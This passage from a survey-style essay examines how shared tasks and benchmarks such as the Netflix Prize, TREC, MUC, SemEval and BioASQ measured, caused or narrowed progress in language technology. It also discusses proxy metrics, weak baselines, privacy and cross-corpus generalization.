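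RMSE also gives popular films most of the weight. Feuerverger and colleagues found that the 1,000 most-rated films, fewer than 6% of the total, accounted for over 62% of the ratings in the training data. Tom Slee, in *Netflix Prize* (2009), plotted the winning entry's error for every film. *Napoleon Dynamite*, a comedy that people tended to love or hate, was still predicted badly. Some films were harder to predict, but this one had 116,362 ratings, so its errors raised contestants' RMSE more than errors on an equally unpredictable film with few ratings.

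Before anyone reached the target, The Noisy Channel's *The Napoleon Dynamite Problem* (2008) praised the contest as a marketing stunt but questioned whether it addressed the problems people have when looking for a film. In Sparck Jones's terms, predicting star ratings was the system's internal objective, and helping someone find a film to enjoy was its external function.

Later evidence supported the doubt. Ryan reports in *Should retailers ditch five star ratings* that Netflix found its members rated films like critics, judging quality rather than their own enjoyment. They often gave documentaries five stars but spent more time watching less distinguished comedies. In a 2016 test, a choice between thumbs up and thumbs down brought in 200% more ratings. Netflix announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* that it was retiring the five-star system, whose ratings the contestants had tried to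 predict.

Prediction accuracy also had a limit, because people do not always give the same film the same rating twice and no system can predict that variation. Amatriain says this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold, which may help explain why the last improvements took so much effort. Feuerverger and colleagues also thought that a 10% improvement was near the best anyone could achieve with the data.

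### Offline scores and live experiments

Netflix judges changes to its recommendations mainly by A/B tests, in which it randomly assigns members to different versions of the service and compares what they do. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe tests that typically last two to six months and measure how much members watch and whether they cancel. These tests measure the company's goals much more directly than RMSE does, but they are slow and need many members. If about half the members in a test remain subscribed, Netflix needs roughly 2 million members in each group to detect a difference in retention of 0.1 percentage points.

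The company therefore screens new algorithms offline first, by giving them past data and checking how highly they would have ranked the titles that members went on to play. But members could only respond to what the old algorithm had shown them, so a new one that recommends very different titles scores poorly, even if people would have liked those titles. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that offline results do not predict live test results as well as they would like, but they rely on offline results for lack of a better option.

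Human judgement can also be wrong. In one example, Netflix compared two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. One list seemed more relevant and included the original British version of the series, but the other, which gave more weight to popularity, did better in the live test.

The mismatch became worse with more powerful models. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, in *Deep learning for recommender systems* (2021), report that some of Netflix's neural networks made large gains offline that disappeared in live tests, and in rare cases the new model did worse than the old one. They attribute this to the use of clicks and plays as a stand-in for long-term satisfaction. A more powerful model fits the stand-in more closely, including where it differs from long-term satisfaction. Well-tuned simple models remained competitive when the only data were records of which titles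 each member had chosen. Deep learning eventually brought large improvements both offline and in live tests, after the researchers added other kinds of data and developed better offline measures.

These findings show why Netflix could not assume that cutting the RMSE by another 1% would keep more people subscribed. They do not show that the prize-winning ensemble would have failed with members, because Netflix has not published a live test of it and the later offline scores mostly measured ranking, not errors in predicted stars. The contest rested on the assumption that personal recommendations improve retention, which Biddle says Netflix needed more than a decade to demonstrate.

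### The members in the data

Netflix tried to protect its members' privacy by replacing their names with numbers and altering some ratings and dates. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that members could still be identified.

Their attack starts with a little information about someone, such as a few films the person has mentioned to a colleague and roughly when they watched them. A program scores every record in the data by how well it matches this information, then accepts the best match if it is good enough. Knowing two to eight ratings could be enough. The ratings could be approximate, the dates could be two weeks out, and some of the information could be completely wrong.

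The attack works because hardly any two members have seen the same combination of films at about the same times, even though hundreds of thousands may have seen any one popular film. For the vast majority of members, Narayanan and Shmatikov found no other similar record in the data. Altering the data more heavily would have made identification harder, but the contest needed accurate ratings, so Netflix could not change them much.

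To show the danger was real, they used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, where some people rate films under their own names. They matched known users to supposedly anonymous Netflix records. Those records included films the users had not discussed publicly and gave clues to their political views and other sensitive matters. Feuerverger and colleagues later described identification as a theoretical possibility, which understates what the two researchers had done.

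Netflix nevertheless announced a second contest when it awarded the prize in 2009. It planned to release members' ages, genders, postcodes and past film choices, and to ask teams to predict what people who had rated no films would like. These details would have made members easier to identify. It was also unclear whether they would improve predictions. Biddle recalls that age and gender had not improved Cinematch's RMSE in 2006, though they might have been more useful for people who had rated nothing.

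In December 2009, four Netflix members sued the company, alleging that the first release had broken a US law that protects the privacy of video rentals. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also raised privacy concerns. Netflix cancelled the second contest in March 2010 and settled the lawsuit a week later.

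## Did shared tasks cause the progress they measured?

Rising scores can't establish that shared tasks caused progress, although supporters often take them as proof that the format works. Scores rose during both MUC and the Netflix Prize, but nobody observed how fast the same fields would have advanced without shared tasks. In the same years, researchers had more data, computers became faster and sponsors spent more money, all of which could have raised scores. Somebody may also have invented the decisive method elsewhere, in which case the contest only measured its effect.

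ImageNet, an image-recognition competition held from 2010 to 2017, illustrates the last possibility. In its third round, a neural network called AlexNet drastically reduced the error rate, and similar networks soon dominated the field. Escalante and Kruchinina, who generally favour competitions, call the contest a catalyst and a solid test bed, but say that it did not itself provoke these advances.

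The effect of the contests is hard to separate from the effects of data and funding, because organisers often supplied the data and sponsors the money. Before TREC, the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. The first TREC, in 1992, offered about 750,000. NIST's slides, *shared data and community evaluations*, explain that the institute paid for what no single research team could have afforded. But a sponsor could also pay for data and give them away without holding a competition, so supporters of shared tasks need evidence of what the competition itself added.

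### Who came for the evaluations

In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012) looked in researchers' careers for the effect of US government evaluations. They studied papers from 1980 to 2008 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences. The whole archive up to 2008 held about 13,000 papers by 11,000 authors.

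They began with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers, such as "template", "slot" and "MUC". Two senior researchers labelled the 100 groups it produced and discarded 27 that did not correspond to a subject, such as a group of pronouns. If the model attributed at least a tenth of a paper to a topic, the paper counted towards that topic, and its authors counted as working on the topic in the year of publication.

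They then counted the people who worked on each pair of topics in each year, and grouped years with similar patterns. This gave four periods: 1980–1988, 1989–1994, 1995–2001 and 2002–2008. The second coincides with most of the MUC conferences, the ATIS tests and a series of DARPA workshops on speech and language. MUC-6, in 1995, falls just outside it.

Authors' movements between topics suggest that the evaluations linked older work to newer methods. Some people moved from MUC to research on measures and experimental methods, and MUC veterans later worked on named entity recognition. To see who stayed in the field, Anderson and colleagues compared the authors in one three-year window with those in the next:

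retention = authors in both windows / authors in either window

If each window had 100 authors and 50 appeared in both, retention would be 50/150, or about 0.33. Among people with at least ten papers, retention jumped when the evaluations began. It fell when they ended but stayed above its level from before they began.

Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in 1989, 25 came from speech recognition. Sixteen of them never published at the ACL conferences again after the evaluations ended, and nine stayed, mostly by turning to language processing. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a large percentage of the speech scientists remained, but nine out of 25 is a minority, and the sample covers only one year's newcomers.

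The study is good evidence that the government programme brought people in, but it can't show whether they came for the tests or for the money. DARPA strongly encouraged the researchers it funded to attend its workshops, and Anderson and colleagues write that funding presumably caused the jump in retention. Retention rose even higher after 2002, which they tentatively link to support from industry and government. Publication records also don't show whether anyone's software improved.

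Church and Hestness, in their survey of 25 years of evaluation, give a reason to think the tests mattered as well. They report the linguist Mark Liberman's explanation that Charles Wayne's emphasis on evaluation succeeded at DARPA because researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour. Taking part became so valuable that many groups joined without funding, which money alone does not explain.

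Measuring results became common well beyond the contests. According to Church and Hestness, few computational linguistics papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but a decade later most did. Reviewers had tended to favour papers from their own school of thought, and numerical results made this harder. But shared tasks were not the only cause of the change. Kenneth Church, who helped lead it, recalls that more text was becoming available than ever before and that researchers wanted to do something with it. Church and Hestness also worry that reviewers now reward good numbers that come with little explanation.

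### What researchers said TREC was worth

NIST, which runs TREC, commissioned the most direct attempt to estimate what would have happened without a shared task. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) compares 1991 to 2009 with a hypothetical history in which nobody created anything like TREC.

They had considered asking researchers what extra costs they would have faced without it, but interviews showed that researchers found this very hard to estimate. Many, especially in companies, said they would have done different research. The study therefore used contingent valuation, a survey method that economists use to put a price on things without a market, such as clean air. It asked people whether TREC had contributed at least a certain sum to their organisation's research, then raised or lowered the sum depending on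 the answer. The sum came from this formula:

proposed value = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is the yearly fee for joining a data consortium, about $20,000 for a university and $200,000 for a company. N is the number of people in the organisation who work on search, R is the share of them the respondent could speak for, and V is the yearly cost of employing one of these people, about $146,000. P is a percentage that starts at 50%, and X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC.

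For example, a respondent might answer for a university group of five that had used TREC for ten years. The survey would first ask whether TREC had been worth at least $3.9 million to the group. If the respondent said yes, the figure would rise to $5.3 million, and if they said no, it would fall to $2.0 million. When people are unsure of a value, the first figure they see tends to influence their answer. Rowe and colleagues acknowledged this problem, which economists call starting-point bias, but thought their sample might be too small for a better method.

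The benefits in the answers added up to $105 million, against about $30 million in costs. With later sums discounted by 7% a year, the benefits were 3.35 times the costs. Extrapolating to organisations that had not answered raised the ratio to 5.07. NIST summarises this as $3 to $5 in benefits for every $1 invested.

These figures come from a small group of people who mostly had reason to like TREC. The researchers advertised the survey on TREC's mailing list, among other places, and used answers from 93 people in the United States, 91 of whom had used TREC's test collections. Companies accounted for about 86% of the reported benefits, but only 28 respondents worked for one. The costs included fees and travel but not participants' time. Rowe and colleagues argue that participants would have been doing research anyway, but the work a contest requires can be considerable, as Hirschman's estimate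 for ATIS showed.

Comparing TREC with an imagined history without it also makes its contribution look larger. Rowe and colleagues concede that another government agency might eventually have started something similar. TREC's contribution would then be a head start of some years, not the whole benefit. Respondents also seem to have valued the data more than the workshops. Of those who used the test collections, 85% called them very important to their research, while 55% of those who attended the workshops said the same of the workshops.

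The study's boldest estimate is that Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching the web without TREC. It is based on a survey whose respondents thought that better search engines had made finding information 215% faster between 1999 and 2009, and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues called these percentages highly subjective and left them out of the ratio. The 32% also fits poorly with the view of Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. He credited TREC with reviving search research but said it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with the size of the web.

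Varian also described a case in which TREC's influence on a product is easier to trace. Around 1994 Eric Brewer, a professor at Berkeley, was looking for search techniques, and colleagues led him to a formula that William Cooper had published at TREC. Brewer used it as the basis of the Inktomi search engine, though Cooper might have published the formula elsewhere without TREC.

### Search gains that did not add up

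Search systems clearly improved in TREC's early years. Rowe and colleagues cite a 1997 study that tested successive versions of systems on the original 1992 collection, so changes in the test could not explain the gains. Most systems had improved significantly, and one, SMART, had gained an average of 20–25% a year. These results do not rule out causes other than TREC.

Later research made much less progress on the same kind of test. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected results published on TREC data since 1998. The workshop version, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), covers 108 papers from two leading conferences. Many papers reported a significant improvement over a baseline, but for ordinary document search, Armstrong and colleagues found no upward trend over the decade in mean average precision, which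 rises when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results. Only three papers reported scores above those of the best original automatic TREC entries.

This was possible because researchers chose their own baselines, and many chose weak ones. On one TREC collection, a free search program called Terrier scored 0.248, which beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Researchers also altered the tests. The 108 papers used 83 variants of 11 basic collections, so readers often could not compare one paper with another.

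A technique that improves a weak baseline may not improve a strong one. Suppose a basic system scores 0.20, and two researchers each add a different technique that raises it to 0.23. If both techniques exploit the same clue, such as words closely related to the query, using them together may still give only 0.23. Each paper would correctly report a gain of 0.03, but the field's total gain would also be only 0.03.

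Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, corrected part of this account. A TREC topic has a short title and longer descriptions of what the user wants, and systems usually do better when they can use all of it. Armstrong and colleagues' charts compared many title-only experiments with top TREC entries that had used the full text. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared title-only results with the best title-only entries, they found that later papers had beaten the TREC record more than once on every collection they re-examined. On two collections, most of the published results had beaten it. The decade therefore produced more progress than people often say.

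But their own experiments confirmed the danger of weak baselines. They took 71 entries from TREC's web search contests and applied techniques to make their search results more varied. A significant gain on a weak entry did not reliably predict a gain on a strong one, and some techniques made strong entries worse.

Weak baselines remained common. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) reviewed 109 papers that had used a TREC collection from 2004. In a third of them, the baseline was worse than the median TREC entry of that year. In 60%, even the best result was worse than that of a standard method run with default settings in a free toolkit. Only six papers beat the best 2004 entry, although this comparison may mix short and long queries.

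### Old methods, properly tuned

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, found a similar problem in film recommendation. They studied MovieLens 10M, a static benchmark of ten million film ratings. Over about five years, papers at leading conferences had reported steadily lower errors on it, and all the new methods appeared far better than matrix factorisation, the method familiar from the Netflix Prize.

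Rendle and colleagues reran the old method more carefully. One version, which averages over many plausible sets of factors, had seemed among the worst but now matched the best published result.

| System | RMSE on MovieLens 10M |
|---|---|
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, as run by researchers proposing newer methods | 0.8197 |
| A leading new method, 2013 | 0.7815 |
| Best new method, 2017 | 0.7634 |
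| Bayesian matrix factorisation, as run by Rendle and colleagues | 0.7633 |
| The same, with additional information used in the Netflix Prize | 0.7485 |

Adding the date of each rating and which films each person had watched, regardless of the ratings they gave, lowered the error by about 0.015. That is nearly as much as the newer methods appeared to have lowered it between 2013 and 2017.

The earlier papers had followed accepted good practice. They used public data, searched for good settings and reported that their gains were statistically significant. But a significance test only shows whether a difference is larger than the random variation between runs. If someone sets up the old method badly, it will score badly every time, and the difference will look reliable. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods might also have improved with more tuning, so their results do not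 prove that the old ones were better.

"On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines" attributes the difference between MovieLens and the Netflix Prize to what each rewarded. A researcher who got a better score from an old method on MovieLens had little hope of publishing it, because conferences wanted new methods. Netflix contestants gained from a lower error however they achieved it, so they kept improving familiar methods. The published error for the most basic form of matrix factorisation fell from 0.9094 in 2007 to 0.8985 through better tuning and training. That drop of about 0.011 was larger than the improvement in the contest's winning score between the 2007 and 2008 Progress Prizes.

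The methods that worked best in the Netflix Prize also worked best on MovieLens a decade later. Koren, who took part in this comparison, had been on the winning Netflix team, so he was not a neutral judge of its methods, but the data are public and others can repeat the comparison.

Together, the studies of search and film ratings partly favour shared tasks. The stalled results in search came from papers that reused TREC's data outside the contest, not from TREC itself. These later researchers had the documents, queries and answers, yet they found it hard to beat the best scores of the original competitors, who had to submit their results without seeing the answers. Data alone evidently did not ensure steady progress. In a contest, every team has a reason to get the most out of its own method, so a new idea has to beat old ones that somebody has tried hard to improve.

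This is better evidence that contests measure progress reliably than that they cause it. Reliable comparisons can speed up research by showing which methods are worth building on, but only if researchers pay attention to them. TREC ran throughout the decade that Armstrong and colleagues studied, and its organisers recorded the best scores every year, but according to Kharazmi and colleagues, few researchers or reviewers took enough notice of them. In music retrieval, researchers who tracked the scores in MIREX, a similar series, moved on to new problems after seeing that results on some tasks had stopped improving. The argument that contests produce strong baselines also relies heavily on the Netflix Prize, which was unusually large and lucrative. An ordinary shared task with ten entrants may not produce such well-tuned systems.

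### What large language models imply

Companies developed large language models mostly outside shared tasks, by training general systems on enormous amounts of text, which required computing power and money. The models' success refutes the strongest version of the causal claim, that language technology needs organised competitions to make major progress. Competitions may still have helped in the early 1990s, when most groups lacked both large collections and an accepted way to compare systems.

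Shared tasks may have provided too little data for the newer methods. Yang and colleagues trained five neural models on TREC's relevance judgements and added them to a strong conventional search system. Only one brought a significant improvement. That model mainly matched words, while most of the others tried to match meanings. Yang and colleagues suggest that TREC's judgements alone may not be enough to train a system to match meanings.

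Shared tasks still supplied some of the tests. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and demonstrated it on translation data from the 2014 WMT competition. As with ImageNet, the contest provided data for testing a new method but had not produced the method. Church and Hestness describe how papers on the early general-purpose models then reported results on a series of standard tasks.

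Rendle and colleagues' argument about incentives helps explain why progress could continue without organised contests. They note that a company with a working product often has good reason to improve established methods, because it gains from better performance even if the method isn't new. Commercial competition can therefore provide some of the motivation that a prize does, but it is less likely to produce fair comparisons, since a company has little reason to tune a competitor's model before comparing it with its own.

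## Do shared tasks narrow the methods researchers use?

Critics who say that contests stifle new ideas may mean that entrants all end up using the same method, that they work on the details of the test instead of the general problem behind it, or that researchers neglect problems and ideas the scoring doesn't reward. A contest can have one of these effects without the others. Netflix contestants, for example, cared only about lowering the RMSE, but they blended hundreds of models to do it. MUC-6 is a useful case because its planners worried about narrow methods in advance and tried to counter them.

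### The tests that MUC-6 dropped

Grishman and Sundheim report that the MUC-6 committee, with strong encouragement from DARPA, proposed three tests of deeper understanding to counter the reliance on local word patterns. The committee called these tests SemEval, for "semantic evaluation", a name that a separate series now uses.

One of the three tests was coreference, which MUC-6 eventually included. Another was word sense disambiguation, in which a system had to choose from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning, the right sense of every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in a text. For example, it might have to decide whether "bank" meant a lender or the side of a river. The third test covered predicate-argument structure, which is roughly who does what to whom. In "McCann hired Kim", a system would have to identify McCann as the subject of "hired" and Kim as its object.

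These tests would have examined the steps inside a system as well as its final output. The committee knew that the tests relied on assumptions about how a program should understand text, which not every researcher shared. If the technology developed differently, the tests could become an irrelevant distraction, so teams would be free to skip them.

In the spring of 1994, volunteers tried the proposed tests on a short newspaper article. WordNet's distinctions between word meanings were sometimes so fine that the volunteers found them very hard to apply consistently. For predicate-argument structure, practically every construction beyond simple clauses and noun phrases raised new questions. Coreference also caused problems, mainly over how to mark parts and wholes, but the committee could avoid these by asking only whether two phrases referred to the same thing. That June, the committee decided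 to keep coreference and drop the other two tests.

The committee dropped the tests of predicate-argument structure and word sense only partly because annotation was difficult. It also considered coreference critical to information extraction, whereas most extraction systems did not build full predicate-argument structures and had little need to tell word senses apart, since they worked on one narrow subject at a time. This reasoning was sensible for an extraction contest, but it was partly circular, because the committee had proposed the tests to push researchers beyond their current methods and then dropped two partly because those methods did not need them.

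### From parsers to patterns

Some teams had already given up deeper analysis. For MUC-3, SRI had used TACITUS, a program meant to make sense of a whole text. It had the highest precision of any entry, but its recall was mediocre and it took 36 hours to process 100 messages. SRI's next system, FASTUS, took 11 minutes. Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues explain in *Description of the FASTUS System Used for MUC-4* that only about 10% of the text in the terrorism reports was relevant to the task, and that the templates had no place for nuances of meaning. A team from the University of Massachusetts had also done well at MUC-3 with a fairly simple system, which suggested that deep analysis was unnecessary.

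FASTUS was a cascade of finite-state patterns. A program matches such a pattern by reading one item at a time and moving to a new state after each item that fits, until it reaches a final state. Each stage of the cascade groups the text into larger units for the next stage to read.

Grishman's *The NYU System for MUC-6 or Where's the Syntax?* shows how a similar system analyzes two sentences without working out the full grammar of either. In the first, a Mr. James is stepping down as chief executive and will retire as chairman. The second is "He will be succeeded by Mr. Dooner, 45." Early stages mark "Mr. Dooner" as a name and "will be succeeded" as a passive verb group. A later pattern matches one person, a passive form of "succeed", the word "by" and another person. The program then links "he" to Mr. James and infers that Mr. Dooner is taking both jobs.

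Such systems made odd mistakes. In one test report, FASTUS merged two separate attacks and recorded El Salvador's vice-president-elect as another man's driver. It also missed two bodyguards because nobody had written a pattern for "traveling with". Even so, only one system at MUC-4 did significantly better than FASTUS. Appelt, Hobbs and colleagues (1995), in *SRI International FASTUS system MUC-6 test results and analysis*, say its performance helped show that finite-state methods were viable for limited tasks.

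New York University took longer to change. Its earlier MUC systems had all begun with a full grammatical analysis of each sentence. The parser that did this could handle only a few sentences a minute, so the team could run it over the training articles once or twice a day at most. This was a serious handicap at MUC-6, where teams had a month to adapt to a new subject. The parser also made some local errors because it had to fit a whole sentence together. Grishman thought a more cautious parser might solve both problems, but building one was too large a research project for the months before a MUC. The team studied FASTUS and replaced its own parser with patterns in late August and early September 1995.

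The new system had the best scenario score at MUC-6. Grishman suggested that the team may have done well because it added sentence forms missing from the training articles, or because it worked later into the night than its rivals. He did not claim that an innovative design was responsible. The team also left out some details of the task, such as interim appointments, because adding more patterns seemed a better use of the time.

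A grammar can treat "Fred runs IBM" and "IBM is run by Fred" as two forms of the same statement. After the change, the team had to write a separate pattern for each form, for every kind of event. In the weeks after MUC-6, the team wrote rules that produced these variants automatically. The system then needed fewer patterns and covered slightly more sentences, so some of the grammar that the team had removed to meet the deadline was useful.

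By MUC-6, most systems used cascades of finite-state patterns, and most scores on the scenario task fell within a narrow range. Grishman and Sundheim suggested that the similar methods may be one reason for the similar scores. They suspected that many teams had solved the same easy problems and were stuck on the same hard ones, but said it would take much more analysis to find out.

The teams had good reasons to converge on finite-state systems, which were fast and quick to adapt, as customers also wanted. The design of the test favoured these systems too. The committee wanted deeper understanding as well as quick adaptation, but the four-week limit rewarded methods that teams could adapt quickly and put anyone with a promising but unfinished parser at a disadvantage.

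Sundheim points out that offering four tasks also encouraged teams to build general systems that could produce several kinds of output, rather than do work that was useful for only one task. Nearly half of the groups entered all four. New York University used the same program for each and changed only the final step.

### What SemEval's entrants chose

Even when organisers offer a variety of problems, participants may crowd into a few. Wysocki and colleagues found this in their study of SemEval tasks from 2012 to 2019. The number of sentiment analysis tasks stayed at three or four a year from 2016, but in 2019 they attracted 542 of the 646 teams, or 84%. Between 2017 and 2019, the number of teams in all other tasks fell from 132 to 104. A task on answering mathematical questions attracted three teams, and one on interpreting time expressions attracted one.

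The gap between simple and complex tasks also widened.

| What systems had to produce | Teams per task, 2012–2017 | Teams per task, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly labels, scores, short texts or entities | 13.9 | 43.5 |
| More complex output, such as answers, timelines, programs or graphs of meaning | 8.3 | 7 |

Wysocki and colleagues suggest that ready-made machine learning software was responsible, because it suited standard classification problems. A beginner could enter a sentiment task without building much from scratch. They conclude that SemEval's role as an entry point for new researchers was becoming more prominent than its role in advancing difficult research.

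Scoring also became less varied. Wysocki and colleagues counted 29 measures, but the five most common accounted for 84% of all uses. Two-thirds of the rarest measures appeared between 2015 and 2017, when organisers were experimenting most with different inputs and outputs. English was the only language in 63 of the series' 96 tasks.

This is good evidence that participation narrowed, but weaker evidence that the scoring was the cause, because organisers used the F-score for many kinds of task, including some that attracted few teams. Translation, for example, seems neglected, with only four SemEval tasks in eight years, but that is probably because translation researchers had their own competition, WMT. Researchers also didn't all use the same method. Deep learning had become common among the best sentiment systems by 2017, but older methods still won some tasks in 2018 and 2019.

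In educational technology, shared tasks seem to have broadened research. *Incentives Of EdTech* (Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 204 papers from 2024 and 2025 on language technology for education. More than 40% were on automatic marking or grammar correction. Recent shared tasks covered three topics that received less attention in papers unconnected to shared tasks: predicting how hard exam questions are, simplifying vocabulary in several languages, and judging how well AI tutors teach.

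The review also shows how a shared task's data can keep researchers' attention on a subject after the task ends. The most popular data sets included a collection of learners' writing from a 2019 shared task on grammar correction. But the three most popular sets together accounted for only 12.9% of all uses of public data, so most uses were of other sets.

### Different tasks, different methods at BioASQ 2026

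Entrants in the same series can converge on different methods for different tasks. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) describes six tasks that attracted 87 teams, 45 of which entered the main question-answering task. Most of the 45 used some form of retrieval-augmented generation. Their systems searched for relevant papers, often reordered the results, and gave the best passages to a general-purpose language model, such as a version of GPT, Gemini or Claude, to write the answer.

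Teams in the extraction tasks mostly used encoders, which are language models that turn the words of a text into numbers so that a program can classify them. In a task on links between gut bacteria and brain disease, most teams took encoders trained on biomedical text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on the task's own examples. Only a few teams tried models that generate text, and these generally scored lower. The strongest teams combined several models in ensembles, and ensembles also led a task on assigning diagnostic codes to Greek hospital letters.

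The scoring is an unlikely cause of the convergence in question answering. Experts assess the paragraph-length answers by hand, and retrieval with a general language model is also common outside contests. Such models are easy to obtain, which may attract teams with little time.

The scoring may have mattered more in extraction, where a system has to mark the exact boundaries of each name. An encoder labels the words in the text itself, while a generative model may identify the right disease but word it slightly differently. Fine-tuned encoders may also have done better because the organisers supplied thousands of annotated documents to train them on. There were too few generative entries to tell these explanations apart.

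One BioASQ team, ixa-sum, built its system for summarising clinical case reports around the evaluation measures. It trained its model by reinforcement learning, rewarding summaries that did well on measures of wording and factual consistency. The system led in most languages on automatic measures of similarity to a reference summary. The organisers also had another language model judge the summaries. In English, it rated the runner-up's slightly higher for faithfulness and clearly higher for completeness (0.94 against 0.83). In French, it rated ixa-sum's higher on both. Training a system to do well on a measure therefore doesn't always make its output worse in other ways, although a language model's judgement is no substitute for a clinician's.

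### Agreeing on the problem

Supporters of shared tasks can reply that some narrowing is necessary, because researchers can't make progress together until they agree on what they are trying to do. Wajdi Zaghouani makes this case in *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, a retrospective on twenty years of work on Arabic language processing.

Zaghouani's example is CheckThat!, a fact-checking series in which one problem was deciding which claims were worth checking. This proved less clear than it had seemed when people tried to annotate examples. Some thought a claim was worth checking if it was important, others if it could be verified, and others if a particular audience was likely to believe it. The teams had to discuss what they meant by "worth checking", and several papers from the series were more about redefining the problem than about raising scores.

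Shared tasks also drew researchers to neglected problems. Zaghouani's group had built a large collection of corrected Arabic texts, and the contests that used it in 2014 and 2015 gave other teams a reason to work on correcting errors in Arabic. Students far from the main research centres met senior researchers through shared tasks, and some of their collaborations continued for years on other subjects.

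The same retrospective supports the critics in one respect. Between 2023 and 2025, Zaghouani's group entered many shared tasks to train students and make itself known. The group produced a lot of papers, but in several entries it mainly fine-tuned existing Arabic models without learning much about the problem. Some subjects, such as measuring the readability of Arabic texts, deserved more time than a shared task allowed.

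Zaghouani also describes how organisers tend to choose questions on which annotators will agree, because a conventional answer key needs one correct answer. People from different countries and backgrounds often disagree about whether an Arabic post is offensive, and a researcher may want to study that disagreement. MUC-6 had dropped word senses partly because annotators could not label them consistently. In both cases, researchers could lose interest in an important problem because it is hard to score.

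This account comes from one person, Zaghouani, who helped organise many of the events praised in it. It is convincing evidence that contests can bring researchers together, but it doesn't show that they were the only way to do so.

### Telling useful convergence from harmful convergence

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested one cause of convergence by running a two-week contest to improve a bioinformatics algorithm. They randomly assigned 733 participants to groups with different rules. In some groups, participants could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest, while in others solutions stayed secret until the end.

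Participants who could see each other's work tried fewer approaches, and their scores rose smoothly until many were close to the best, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which promotes experiments in innovation policy. Secrecy led more people to take part and explore independently, but they spent much of their effort on poor approaches. In this contest, sharing produced better solutions with less effort. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because they tested only one setting. The experiment also compared sharing and secrecy only within a contest, so it can't show whether contests themselves narrow research.

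In a series such as MUC, teams learned about each other's systems between contests, which may be how methods spread. SRI learned from the University of Massachusetts, and New York University learned from SRI. The Innovation Growth Lab concludes that early sharing is probably more useful when somebody has already found an effective solution, while secrecy may work better when nobody has. By the same reasoning, copying the winner is more likely to be harmful in a new field, where the first winning method may be far from the best possible.

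Researchers could also compare systems' errors. If systems built in similar ways still make different mistakes, the field has kept some useful variety. In BioCreative II, a combination of the name-finding systems beat the best single system, so those systems had not become interchangeable. Comparing errors at MUC-6 would show whether the teams were really stuck on the same hard problems.

Organisers could test whether the scoring narrows the choice of methods by scoring the same output in another way, as BioASQ did with its summaries. If a popular method loses its lead when experts judge the results, the original measure probably favoured it. If it keeps its lead on several measures and on new kinds of text, teams had good reason to adopt it.

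New York University used its parser in the MUC-6 rehearsal and patterns in the formal test, but the subject also changed from labour negotiations to executive succession, so the results are not comparable. A better test of the deadline's effect would have equally skilled teams use the two methods on the same subject and keep working after the first month. If the parser caught up, the deadline would have made it look less useful than it was.

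Researchers can abandon a good idea because it scores badly at first, and this is the hardest harm to detect. Old workshop papers describe many of the losing methods, some of which researchers could try again with more data and faster computers.

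## Do scores and rankings hold beyond the test set?

Like the Netflix Prize, most shared tasks test systems on new data of the same kind as the training data, so scores may fall on other kinds of text. A different sample of questions or a different measure may put another team first. A system may also score well because its training data included the test data.

### Finding diseases in other people's abstracts

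Researchers can check whether a score holds on other texts by training a system on one collection and testing it on another. Kühnel and Fluck (2022), in *We are not ready yet*, did this with programs that find disease names. Their search engine for COVID-19 preprints used published programs that had F-scores above 85% on standard tests. The same programs did much worse on COVID-19 articles that the two researchers annotated themselves.

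They then compared six programs on the two collections developers normally use for this job. These were the NCBI Disease corpus, from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, and BC5CDR, from the fifth BioCreative. Every program did worse on the collection it had not trained on, by an average of 19 points of F-score. The worst, TaggerOne, fell from 83 to 52. The table gives the F-scores of BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers.

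| BioBERT's training data | NCBI test | BC5CDR test | COVID-19 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI | 87.3 | 68.8 | 36.1 |
| BC5CDR | 68.0 | 83.1 | 22.9 |
| Both | 86.9 | 83.6 | not reported |

Each column of the table uses the same test, so differences within a column can't be due to one test being harder than another. BioBERT scored 19 points lower on the NCBI test when trained on BC5CDR instead of NCBI, and 14 points lower on the BC5CDR test when trained on NCBI instead of BC5CDR. Training on both collections almost eliminated the loss. The model could evidently handle both kinds of text, but neither collection alone was enough training. These results don't show whether the model trained on both would do well on a third kind of text.

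Other comparisons have found losses larger and smaller than these. Giorgi and Bader found that the F-scores of neural networks fell by 31% on average on an unfamiliar collection, as cited in *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* (Sänger, Garda and colleagues, 2024). But on a collection about small RNA molecules and disease, Kühnel and Fluck's BioBERT models scored only about three points below a version trained on that collection.

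### Names the model had already seen

Part of the loss comes from memorised names. Kühnel and Fluck found a 70% overlap between the diseases in the NCBI training set and those in the NCBI test set, but only a 32% overlap with those in the BC5CDR test set.

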